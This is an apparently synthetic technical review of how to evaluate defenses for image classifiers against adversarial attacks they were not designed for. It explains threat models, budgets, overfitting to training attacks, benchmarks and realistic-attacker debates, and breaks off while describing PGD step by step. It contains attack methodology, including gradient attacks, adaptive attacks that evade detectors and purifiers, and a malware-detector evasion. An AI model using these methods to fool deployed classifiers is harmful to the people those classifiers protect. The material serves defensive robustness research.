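# Testing adversarial defenses against attacks unseen during design: PGD, CW, Square, MCG, DeCoW and BPDA with EOT

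## Background: adversarial examples, defenses and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy demonstrated such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and most work since then has used image classifiers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, shows a typical case. The image classifier VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence. After an attack that changes each color value by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the classifier mislabels the photograph, though a person still sees a robin.

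A defense is any change to a model's training, input, internals or output meant to keep classification correct under attack. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most are soon shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. Often the designers had run the attacks that existed at the time, with default settings, and someone later tried a different one. So it matters whether a defense survives attacks its designers did not use, and measuring that requires careful definitions.

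### The formal definition and the budget

Write x for an input (an image from the test set, say), y for its true label and C(x) for the label that the classifier assigns. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example when

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ y.

Here D is a distance measure, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a change that is small under D does not change the true class. If ε is so large that an attacker can redraw a handwritten 3 as an 8, a classifier that outputs "8" is correct.

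An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so an attacker proves more by succeeding at one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that for a defender, it is harder to argue robustness to untargeted attacks.

For images, D is usually a norm of the difference δ = x′ − x. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels, the format used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any one of these numbers, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, √(Σ δᵢ²), which combines the changes to all of them.

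Image files typically store each of those numbers as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. This is why the common budget ε = 8/255, about 0.031, is written as a fraction of 255. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this budget lets the attacker change every number in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but a red value of 3 can only end up between 0 and 11 because the result must still be a valid image.

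An ℓ2 budget instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1. Within that ℓ2 budget, an attacker could change one color value alone from zero to full, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, or move all 3,072 values by about 4.6 levels each. Shifting every value by 8 levels stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit. Neither budget contains the other, so a good score under one norm does not imply a good score under the other.

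The choice of 8 is arbitrary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the Inception v3 network misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is a single level. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, also allow 64/255 on product photos in a web shop. People can see a change of that size, but two annotators still classified the perturbed photos at least as accurately as the clean ones. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor match for real-world threats, but argue that they are still useful because a model that fails within such a budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

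### Logits, loss and the gradient

A classifier network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Carlini and Wagner write this as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) denotes the logits. Some attacks work on the logits directly and others on the probabilities.

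The loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Suppose the network gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Softmax gives that class a probability of 0.67, so the loss is 0.41. If an attacker's changes to the image shift the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0, the true class's probability drops to 0.38, the loss rises to 0.98, and the network predicts the second class instead.

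To find such changes, an attacker would ideally use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. It has one entry for each color value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. (Training instead holds the image fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights.) The attacker raises each value whose entry is positive by ε and lowers each value whose entry is negative by ε. To a first approximation, this increases the loss by ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values. Because an image has so many values, changes too small to see can add up to a large increase in the loss, even when the entries are tiny. If the entries' absolute values average 0.01 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96, which is more than the 0.57 that flipped the label above.

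Computing ∇ₓL exactly requires the network's weights and, if the system has a defense, a usable gradient through the defense. Some defenses make that gradient missing, random or misleading without eliminating adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The quantity everyone would like to know is the worst case over all permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues write one version of it as the average, over the data, of

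max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε.

That maximum is usually intractable to compute for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and count the errors. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack that finds errors on 40% of the images proves that true robust accuracy is at most 60%, but a better attack may find errors on 95%. Carlini and Wagner note that the bound may not be useful if the attacks are weak and fail often. Proving a lower bound is possible in principle but much harder in practice.

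Attack success rate and robust accuracy often don't add up to 100%, because many evaluations attack only the inputs that the system classified correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), for instance, draws its 500 test samples from such inputs. If a system classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack, and the attack fools it on 300 of those 900, the attack success rate is 33% and robust accuracy is 60%. With targeted attacks the sum falls further below 100%, because an image given a wrong label other than the target counts as a failure for the attacker and as an error for the system.

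### Four kinds of defense

Adversarial training changes the model itself. The network trains on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, until it learns to classify them. In the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, as Athalye and colleagues restate it, training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum represents training. Because the exact inner maximum can't be computed in practice, training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the loss in small steps while keeping the perturbation within the budget.

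Purification cleans the input before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged, so the system computes f(P(x)) instead of f(x). Lossy compression is a simple example. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. The compression is meant to discard the attacker's fine-grained changes along with other detail. More elaborate purifiers add noise to the image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a generative model that learned to turn noise into pictures. Purifiers are appealing partly because they can be placed in front of any existing classifier without retraining it.

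A random input transformation makes it hard for the attacker to predict what the classifier will receive. In the cropping defense from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), the system draws 30 random crops of the image, rescales them and averages the classifier's predictions. The intuition, according to *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018), is that a perturbation computed for pixels in one position loses its effect when the pixels move.

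Detection defenses try to reject adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examines ten detectors, several of which train a second neural network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. To defeat a defense of this kind, the attacker needs a single image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Evaluations also have to count false alarms, because a detector that rejects every image is perfectly robust but useless.

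These categories overlap in practice. A diffusion purifier that adds fresh noise to every image is also a random transformation, and a designer can combine any of these defenses with an adversarially trained network.

### What the attacker may know

Papers assume different combinations of attacker knowledge and access. The attacker may know the classifier's architecture (its layers and how they connect) and its weights. The attacker may also know how the defense works and, if it is random, the distribution it draws from. Separately, the attacker may know the random values drawn for a particular image. The attacker may also be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, which can be a full set of class scores or just the winning label.

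Carlini and colleagues use Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography, to decide what to assume the attacker knows. Under this rule, the defender keeps only something small secret, such as a key, and assumes the attacker knows the algorithm. They ask that the secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each classification meets these requirements, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

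In the usual white-box setting, as Athalye and colleagues define it, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the defense and the distribution of its randomness, but not the random values drawn at test time. Hoang and colleagues also give the attacker the random generator and its seeds. They grant that such an attacker may be less practical, but the test exposes defenses that survive mainly because the attacker cannot guess the random values.

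A black-box attacker has no access to the target model's parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this attacker as having minimal knowledge or none, possibly with query access that returns labels or confidence scores. Scores give the attacker much more information than labels, because a small change to the input can shift a score without changing the label. The strictest setting, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* calls "transfer-only", rules out gradients, queries and any adaptation to the target. The attacker must compute the adversarial example on their own surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target.

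| Attacker | Architecture and weights | Defense and distribution of its randomness | Random values drawn | Query outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | no | can compute them |
| White-box with known seeds | yes | yes | yes | can compute them |
| Gray-box (sense adopted below) | yes | no | no | not needed |
| Black-box, query attack | no | no | no | scores or labels |
| Black-box, transfer attack | no | no | no | none |

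A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so real robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. This does not extend to individual attacks, because a white-box attack can do worse than a crude black-box one if it relies on gradients that the defense has made unreliable.

### Three meanings of "gray-box"

Papers agree that gray-box lies somewhere between white-box and black-box, but they differ on exactly what it covers. *SoK* (2025), a study of defenses against backdoors in models, uses the term for any setting that is neither white-box nor black-box.

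Hoang and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purification in front of it, and so computes the attack as if the classifier stood alone. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the word the same way in *VideoPure*, which defends video classifiers, as do Lin and colleagues, who also call this attacker "purifier-unaware". The usage goes back at least to *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, where the attacker has the networks but not the transformations applied at test time. Sharad and colleagues reason that such an attacker is not black-box, because they know the classifier fully, and not white-box either, because they do not know the defense.

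Räber and colleagues use the term "gray-box" differently. Their gray-box attacker knows that the defense exists and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. This attacker is much stronger than Hoang and colleagues' gray-box attacker and can mount an adaptive attack, which is one built for this particular defense. Räber and colleagues class Hoang and colleagues' gray-box setting as black-box, even though their black-box attacker may use the classifier's gradients.

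In the survey by Guo and colleagues, a gray-box attacker has incomplete knowledge of the classifier. The attacker might know its architecture but not its weights, or have similar training data, and would typically train a surrogate. NIST also lists an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, as well as one who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), which deals with graph data, the gray-box attacker sees the graph and its labels.

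From here on, gray-box means that the attacker knows the classifier fully but knows nothing about the defense. One setting of the defense by Hoang and colleagues keeps 84.17% accuracy against their gray-box attack and 69.08% against an attacker who knows everything, including the seeds, both on the same CIFAR-10 test set with a budget of 8/255. A reader who used Räber and colleagues' definition of gray-box would think the defense kept 84.17% against a much better-informed attacker.

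The term "white-box" can also be misleading. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector, lists PGD on the classifier's loss as "standard white-box" and reserves "adaptive white-box" for attacks that also try to evade the detector. The standard attack uses full access to the classifier but does not try to evade the detector, so it is a gray-box test in this report's terms.

Lin and colleagues make a realistic case for gray-box testing, in which the attacker knows the model but not the defense. Anyone who supplies a picture to a web page can compute a perturbation on the openly available model behind an AI agent, without knowing which purifier the operator has installed. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense, and call resistance to them a bare minimum that in no way suggests resistance to further attacks. A gray-box score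 is a fair estimate of the damage from attackers who haven't looked into the defense, for as long as they don't, but a poor estimate of robustness. Lin and colleagues also attack through the purifier, and treat the remaining accuracy as an upper bound on robustness.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

An attack is unseen if nobody used it to train, tune or select the defense, so the same attack can be unseen for one defense and not for another. PGD, for example, is unseen for JPEG compression, which was designed without adversarial examples in mind, but not for a network trained on PGD examples. An attack can also be new to a defense in different ways, and a drop in accuracy means something different in each case.

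An unseen attack may keep the same perturbation budget, and so the same set of permitted images, but search that set with a different algorithm. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) gives the standard reason for using such an attack: adversarially trained models are trained on PGD examples, so a PGD-based test overestimates their robustness. It therefore tests those models with AutoAttack, a fixed package of several attacks. Because the permitted images are the same, a drop in accuracy means the defender's earlier figure was too high by that amount.

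An unseen attack may use a different kind of perturbation, such as one measured in another norm or a slight warping of the image, which norms describe badly. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples provides limited robustness under other distance measures. A drop in accuracy under a new kind of perturbation does not refute a defense's claim about the original kind. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ norm under 0.1 are useful research but do not break the defense, because the paper made no claim about them. Such examples still matter to anyone thinking of deploying the system, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within the paper's perturbation budget.

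An unseen attack may also be an adaptive attack, which someone builds against a particular defense after that defense is fixed. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation. An adaptive attack can reuse existing methods. *A Few Large Shifts* runs ordinary PGD at the ordinary budget of 8/255, but on an objective that combines the classifier's loss with the detector's score, so that the resulting image has to fool both. Adaptive attacks normally stay within the defense's own threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) re-evaluates published defenses under their own threat models, so a successful attack there counts as a break. Designers should run adaptive attacks on their own defenses. But if they then adjust a defense until the attack fails, that attack has become part of the tuning, and someone has to build a new one to test the adjusted version.

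## Why a defense should be tested on attacks it was not designed against

A claim of robustness covers every image within the perturbation budget, but a test includes only a few of them. This gap is the basic reason to test a defense on attacks it was not designed against.

### From the claim to the measured score

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019, revised 2023) defines robustness using a perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an input that the attacker may submit. The system scores 1 on an input if it labels every member of the set correctly and 0 otherwise. True robust accuracy is the average of these scores over the data.

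The set is enormous. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. A 20-step run of PGD visits 20 of them. If one of the 20 fools the classifier, the matter is settled and the input scores 0. If none does, the input might still have an adversarial example somewhere else in the set. So every failure an attack finds is real, but a pass proves nothing about the images it didn't try. This is why a measured score is an upper bound, and the size of the error has a simple form:

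measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + missed share.

The missed share is the fraction of inputs that have an adversarial example within the budget that the attack failed to find. If a system has 60% accuracy under an attack and its true robust accuracy is 35%, the missed share is 25%.

Tuning a defense against one attack tends to increase the share of inputs that are vulnerable but that the attack fails to break. Suppose a designer builds ten versions of a defense, all with a true robust accuracy of 35%, and the attack misses between 5% and 25% of inputs depending on the version. The designer sees scores from 40% to 60% and keeps the version with 60%, though it is no more robust than the others. In practice tuning also picks up real improvements, but the designer can't tell from the score how much of the gain is real. Adversarial training does the same kind of selection much more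 thoroughly, because it adjusts millions of weights to do well against the training attack.

An attack that wasn't used in designing a defense will often give a tighter bound on the defense's robust accuracy, because the design choices weren't selected to increase the share of adversarial examples that this attack misses. The attack also has to be good at finding adversarial examples. Random noise is an unseen attack for most defenses, but it finds almost none.

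### The difference from ordinary held-out testing

Keeping a few attacks away from training is a weaker precaution than the usual practice of keeping test data away from it. If a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 randomly drawn test images right, the standard error of that figure is 0.3 percentage points, and the estimate will hold for future images from the same source. The same statistics apply to the starting images in a robustness test, which are also drawn at random, but not to the perturbations, because an opponent chooses them.

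Suppose one in a million permitted perturbations makes a classifier mislabel a certain image. A tester who tries a thousand random ones will almost certainly see no error, while an attacker who follows the gradient may need only a few steps. In the original version of the ImageNet-UA paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), light artificial snow optimized to fool the classifier caused more errors than heavy random snow. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their attacks with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of random corruptions. Models that did well on ImageNet-C also tended to do well on unoptimized versions of the attacks, but after optimization the results were more like those of norm-bounded attacks.

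Attackers can also adapt to a defense after it is built. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Past attacks are therefore not a random sample of future ones, and a standard error computed from past attacks doesn't account for the difference. Athalye and colleagues conclude that a defense has to withstand possible future attacks as well as existing ones. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), in most research a network counts as robust if it has a theoretical or empirical guarantee of correctly classifying a certain percentage of adversarially modified test inputs. An empirical guarantee holds only until someone finds a better way to modify the inputs.

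### Overfitting to the training attack

The clearest demonstration comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes the single gradient step described in the previous section, moving every color value by the full ε. Training on FGSM takes much less computation than training on PGD because FGSM needs only one gradient per image.

Tang and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Overfitting Does Matter*, trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 this way, with a budget of 8/255. It classified 94.41% of FGSM examples correctly, but only 0.18% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack, even though both attacks search the same set of permitted images. Tang and Zhang also cite other researchers' earlier networks that reached up to 80% on FGSM and failed almost completely on PGD.

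The 94.41% accuracy under FGSM should look suspicious even without a PGD result, since the same network classified only 86.33% of unaltered images correctly. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Here FGSM made the images easier to classify. One likely explanation is that a single full-size step ends at a corner of the box of permitted images, and the network's gradient determines which corner. Training can then succeed by making the gradient point to a harmless corner, while the network remains vulnerable elsewhere in the box.

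Training on PGD holds up much better than training on FGSM, as long as the attacker changes pixel values within the same limit. Tang and Zhang's PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 48.91% against 20-step PGD, 47.7% against 100-step PGD and 43.3% against the AutoAttack package. The score from the familiar attack was therefore too high by at least 5.6 percentage points, a real error but far smaller than the drop in the FGSM-trained network's score. But the same PGD-trained network, which had learned to handle small changes in color values, scored only 0.35% against an attack that slightly distorts the image by moving pixels instead of changing their values.

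### Training under one norm and testing under another

*Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares several defenses on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier. It tests them against AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 1, and StAdv, an attack that warps the image. The figures are percentages, and the results for adversarial training come from earlier work.

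| Defense | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Adversarial training on all three | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 |
| DiffPure (diffusion purifier) | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |
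| AGDM (their own purifier) | 89.3 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 59.4 |

Each specialist does best on the kind of perturbation it was trained on. Some robustness carries over between the two norms, particularly from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, but almost none carries over between either norm and warping. Training on all three at once gives more even results, but the model does worse on each kind than the specialist does. It also doesn't solve the problem of unseen attacks, since attacks other than those three remain unseen.

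The two purifiers, DiffPure and AGDM, look far better. A plausible reason for DiffPure's scores is that its diffusion model was not trained on adversarial examples, so it could not overfit to a particular attack. This only partly explains AGDM's scores, because AGDM guides a pre-trained diffusion model with a classifier that was trained on adversarial examples. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, propose a purifier that needs no pre-trained model. They report that its average robust accuracy across different norms is 26.45% higher than that of adversarial training. They also argue that a method with no fixed parameters will be harder to attack with existing techniques. That may be so, but the argument does not cover new attacks.

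A defense can score well on several kinds of perturbation while its true robustness to all of them is much lower, because each score is only an upper bound. Lin, Tao and colleagues also ran PGD with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over a purifier's random noise. On CIFAR-10, with the same classifier architecture and ℓ∞ budget for both attacks, DiffPure scored 70.64% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They tested on 512 images, so the standard error is about 2 points, too small for chance to explain the gap. A leading adversarially trained network scored about 66% under both attacks. A reader who saw only the AutoAttack results would have wrongly picked DiffPure as the more robust defense, although it scored about 19 points lower than that network under PGD with EOT.

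### ImageNet-UA: a benchmark of attacks held back from training

ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that Kang and colleagues introduced and Kaufmann and colleagues later rebuilt, tests image classifiers on kinds of perturbation the defender did not train on. The revised version has nineteen attacks, eight of which count toward the score. One attack overlays rings that resemble wood grain, another splits the image into bars and shifts their color channels, and others add snow, pixelate blocks of the image or warp it.

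All nineteen attacks use a differentiable function A(x, δ) that takes the image x and a list of adjustable numbers δ and produces the altered image. For snow, δ controls the intensity of the individual flakes. PGD searches for a δ that makes the classifier fail, within a limit on the size of δ. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study to check that people could still recognize what the altered images showed at the distortion level used for the main score. That score is the plain average of the model's accuracies under eight of the attacks. Designers may tune on the other eleven but must keep these eight out of training.

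An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly and averages 1.6% on the unseen attacks. ℓ∞ adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy to 54.5% and raises its accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack from zero to 38.9%, but raises its average on the unseen attacks to only 10.0%. Training on ℓ2 perturbations instead gives 34.1% under the ℓ∞ attack and 13.9% on the unseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and bigger network with no adversarial training, scores 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack and 19.2% on the unseen ones. The two measures are correlated across models, but a particular model's ℓ∞ robustness is a poor guide to its accuracy on unseen attacks.

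The original version contains an experiment that gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Kang and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with increasingly large ℓ∞ budgets. They scored each network relative to networks trained on the attack being tested, so a score of 100 means roughly matching those networks. As the training budget rose from 4 to 32 levels, the ℓ∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average score on six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Clean accuracy also fell, from 83.9% to 70.8%, which could explain the lower score on unseen attacks. But one of the ℓ2-trained networks had even lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, and still scored 50.5 on the unseen attacks. It is more likely that training with large ℓ∞ budgets specialized the networks to ℓ∞ attacks and made them less robust to other attacks.

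An average over attacks can also flatter a defense. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 keeps 23.9% accuracy under the wood-grain attack and 0.7% under an attack that overlays colored polygons. The average of 10.0% describes an opponent who picks one of the eight attacks at random, whereas a real opponent would pick the polygons. (How to score a defense against an opponent who can choose is a matter for the section on combining attacks.)

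A more recent experiment perturbs the frequencies of images. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) attacked three ImageNet classifiers by altering the magnitudes, the phases, the pixels or combinations of these, then passed the altered images through a diffusion purifier. The attacks mostly distorted fine detail when targeting ResNet-50 and coarser patterns when targeting the other two classifiers, which were transformer-based.

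For ResNet-50, purification raised accuracy under attack by up to 772% relative to the unprotected classifier, and reduced clean accuracy by 8.62% on average. The 772% gain is less impressive than it sounds because it started from a low baseline. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the attack must have left the unprotected classifier with less than 12%. Amerehi and Healy computed their attacks on the classifier alone, which makes this a gray-box test. The kind of perturbation was new to the purifier, but the attacks weren't designed to get around it.

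### Attacks that fail together

Using several unseen attacks helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Suppose six attacks each miss half of the vulnerable inputs. If their misses are independent, all six miss a given vulnerable input with probability (1/2)⁶, so together they miss about 1.6% of them. If all six miss the same inputs for the same reason, together they miss 50%, as many as one attack alone. Judging an evaluation therefore requires knowing how its attacks work as well as how many there are.

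Tang and Zhang's own defense, a purifier built on the overfitted FGSM network described above, shows how this can happen. The network first predicts a label for the incoming image. The purifier then takes one FGSM step away from that label, and the network classifies the result. If an attack has pushed the image into a wrong class, this step tends to bring it back. But if the network's first prediction was correct, the step pushes the image away from the correct label.

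On CIFAR-10, the defense keeps 79.06% accuracy against 20-step PGD and 76.34% against AutoAttack, but only 61.41% against FGSM, the simplest of the three attacks. Tang and Zhang explain that FGSM rarely fools this network, so the purifier mostly receives images the network still classifies correctly, and the purifier's own changes then cause the errors. The stronger attacks do fool the network when it has no purifier, but the purifier is good at repairing the images they produce. All three attacks use the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the defense's true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 61.41%, despite the higher AutoAttack score.

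A variant that combines the defense with an adversarial-training method called MART appears to do even better. It scores 73.69% and 69.78% against PGD with 20 and 100 steps, 72.11% against AutoAttack, 92.38% and 90.05% against two attacks that look for the smallest ℓ2 change, and 85.7% against the pixel-shifting attack. But it scores only 23.25% against a seventh attack, TI-DIM, and a designer could reasonably have stopped testing after the first six. TI-DIM is also an iterative gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, but it smooths its gradients so that the perturbation works on more than one model.

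Three of the first six scores were higher than the variant's clean accuracy of 84.06%, which was a warning sign. As with FGSM earlier, those attacks raised the classifier's accuracy.

ImageNet-UA's attacks may also share a weakness. They produce very different images, but all use PGD to optimize δ, so a defense that disrupts gradients could defeat them all. Kaufmann and colleagues address this by requiring defenses to let the attacker compute gradients. The benchmark therefore tests defenses with usable gradients and was not designed to expose flaws in others. Kang and colleagues also say that it does not guarantee robustness against every conceivable attack.

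### The dispute over realistic attackers

Many practitioners doubt that adversarial attacks matter outside the laboratory, because real attackers rarely have a model's weights and don't seem to use gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the best-known case for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures of deployed AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and of the rest, those the team examined used decades-old tricks.

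Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams needed 320 and 608 queries and relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that a defense that stops only attackers with limited knowledge still has value. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they admit at the end of their conference slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

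Later papers repeat the objection for particular settings. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection systems. An outside attacker can't see such a system's gradients or query it freely, and can't change the features it examines at will because they constrain one another. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is one part of a larger pipeline.

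Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when a robust model is worth the accuracy it loses. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models do equally well when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the extra cost of training it.

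Few robust image classifiers come close to that. The ResNet-50 in ImageNet-UA went from 76.1% to 54.5% clean accuracy, so by this formula adversarial training would be worthwhile only if more than 28% of inputs were attacks. That result depends heavily on treating all errors as equally harmful, and Raff and colleagues note that a fraudulent loan may cost orders of magnitude more than an honest mistake. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even point drops to about 0.4% of inputs. The formula is also generous to the robust model, because it assumes 54.5% accuracy under attack, whereas the ResNet-50 scored 38.9% under the ℓ∞ attack. Doing this calculation properly requires a trustworthy figure for accuracy under attack, which a score from a familiar attack does not provide.

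The main reply to the objection is that secrecy is a separate assumption from robustness, and a fragile one. Keeping the weights private makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove any of them. How long they stay harder to find depends on factors unrelated to the classifier, such as leaks, staff and the decision to release a model openly.

Gmail's malware scanning used a model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send the file to a suitable specialized scanner. Google had also published Magika, with the same parameters, as open-source software. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, suspected that the two models were the same and confirmed it by sending samples through Gmail with Google's permission, which let them run a full white-box attack on a production system. Changing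 13 bytes of a malware file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and a file sent to the wrong scanner had a better chance of escaping detection.

Nasr and colleagues agree with practitioners that there are very few known cases of attackers using gradients to cause harm, and they treat a small, well-defined secret as a legitimate part of a defense, as it is in cryptography. Against the defense they developed, which Google has deployed, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. But they also measured what attacks could still achieve with the secret in place, and they note that an attacker without the weights can still send queries or transfer an attack from another model. An evaluation can report accuracy against a fully informed attacker and, separately, how much secrecy adds. A single test against an uninformed attacker mixes the two, and its result may no longer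 hold once the weights leak.

The practitioners' evidence supports more testing with unseen attacks in one respect. The phishing pages that caused problems for the detector weren't small perturbations, and most were outside its training data. Attackers who ignore gradients usually ignore perturbation budgets too. A company worried about them would learn little from testing with a weaker version of PGD, and more from attacks that change inputs in ways the detector's designers hadn't considered.

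## White-box gradient attacks: PGD and CW

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) appear in most evaluations of image defenses. Both follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the image, so both need the classifier's weights. PGD searches for an image with a high loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while CW searches for the smallest change that causes an error. An evaluator can compute either attack through the whole defended system, which makes it a white-box test, or on the classifier alone, which makes it a gray-box test.

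### How PGD works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established PGD as the usual attack for both training and testing. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Random start: add a random number between −ε and ε to every color value.
2. Gradient step: compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, then raise each value by a fixed step α if its gradient entry is positive and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
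3. Projection: move any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. Take again the color value of 120 that may range from 112 to 128 at ε = 8/255, and let α = 2/255, so that it moves 2 levels at a time. Suppose the random start puts it at 127. If its gradient entry is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. By the next iteration the other 3,071 values of a CIFAR-10 image have moved too, so the entry may have turned negative, and the value then drops to 126.

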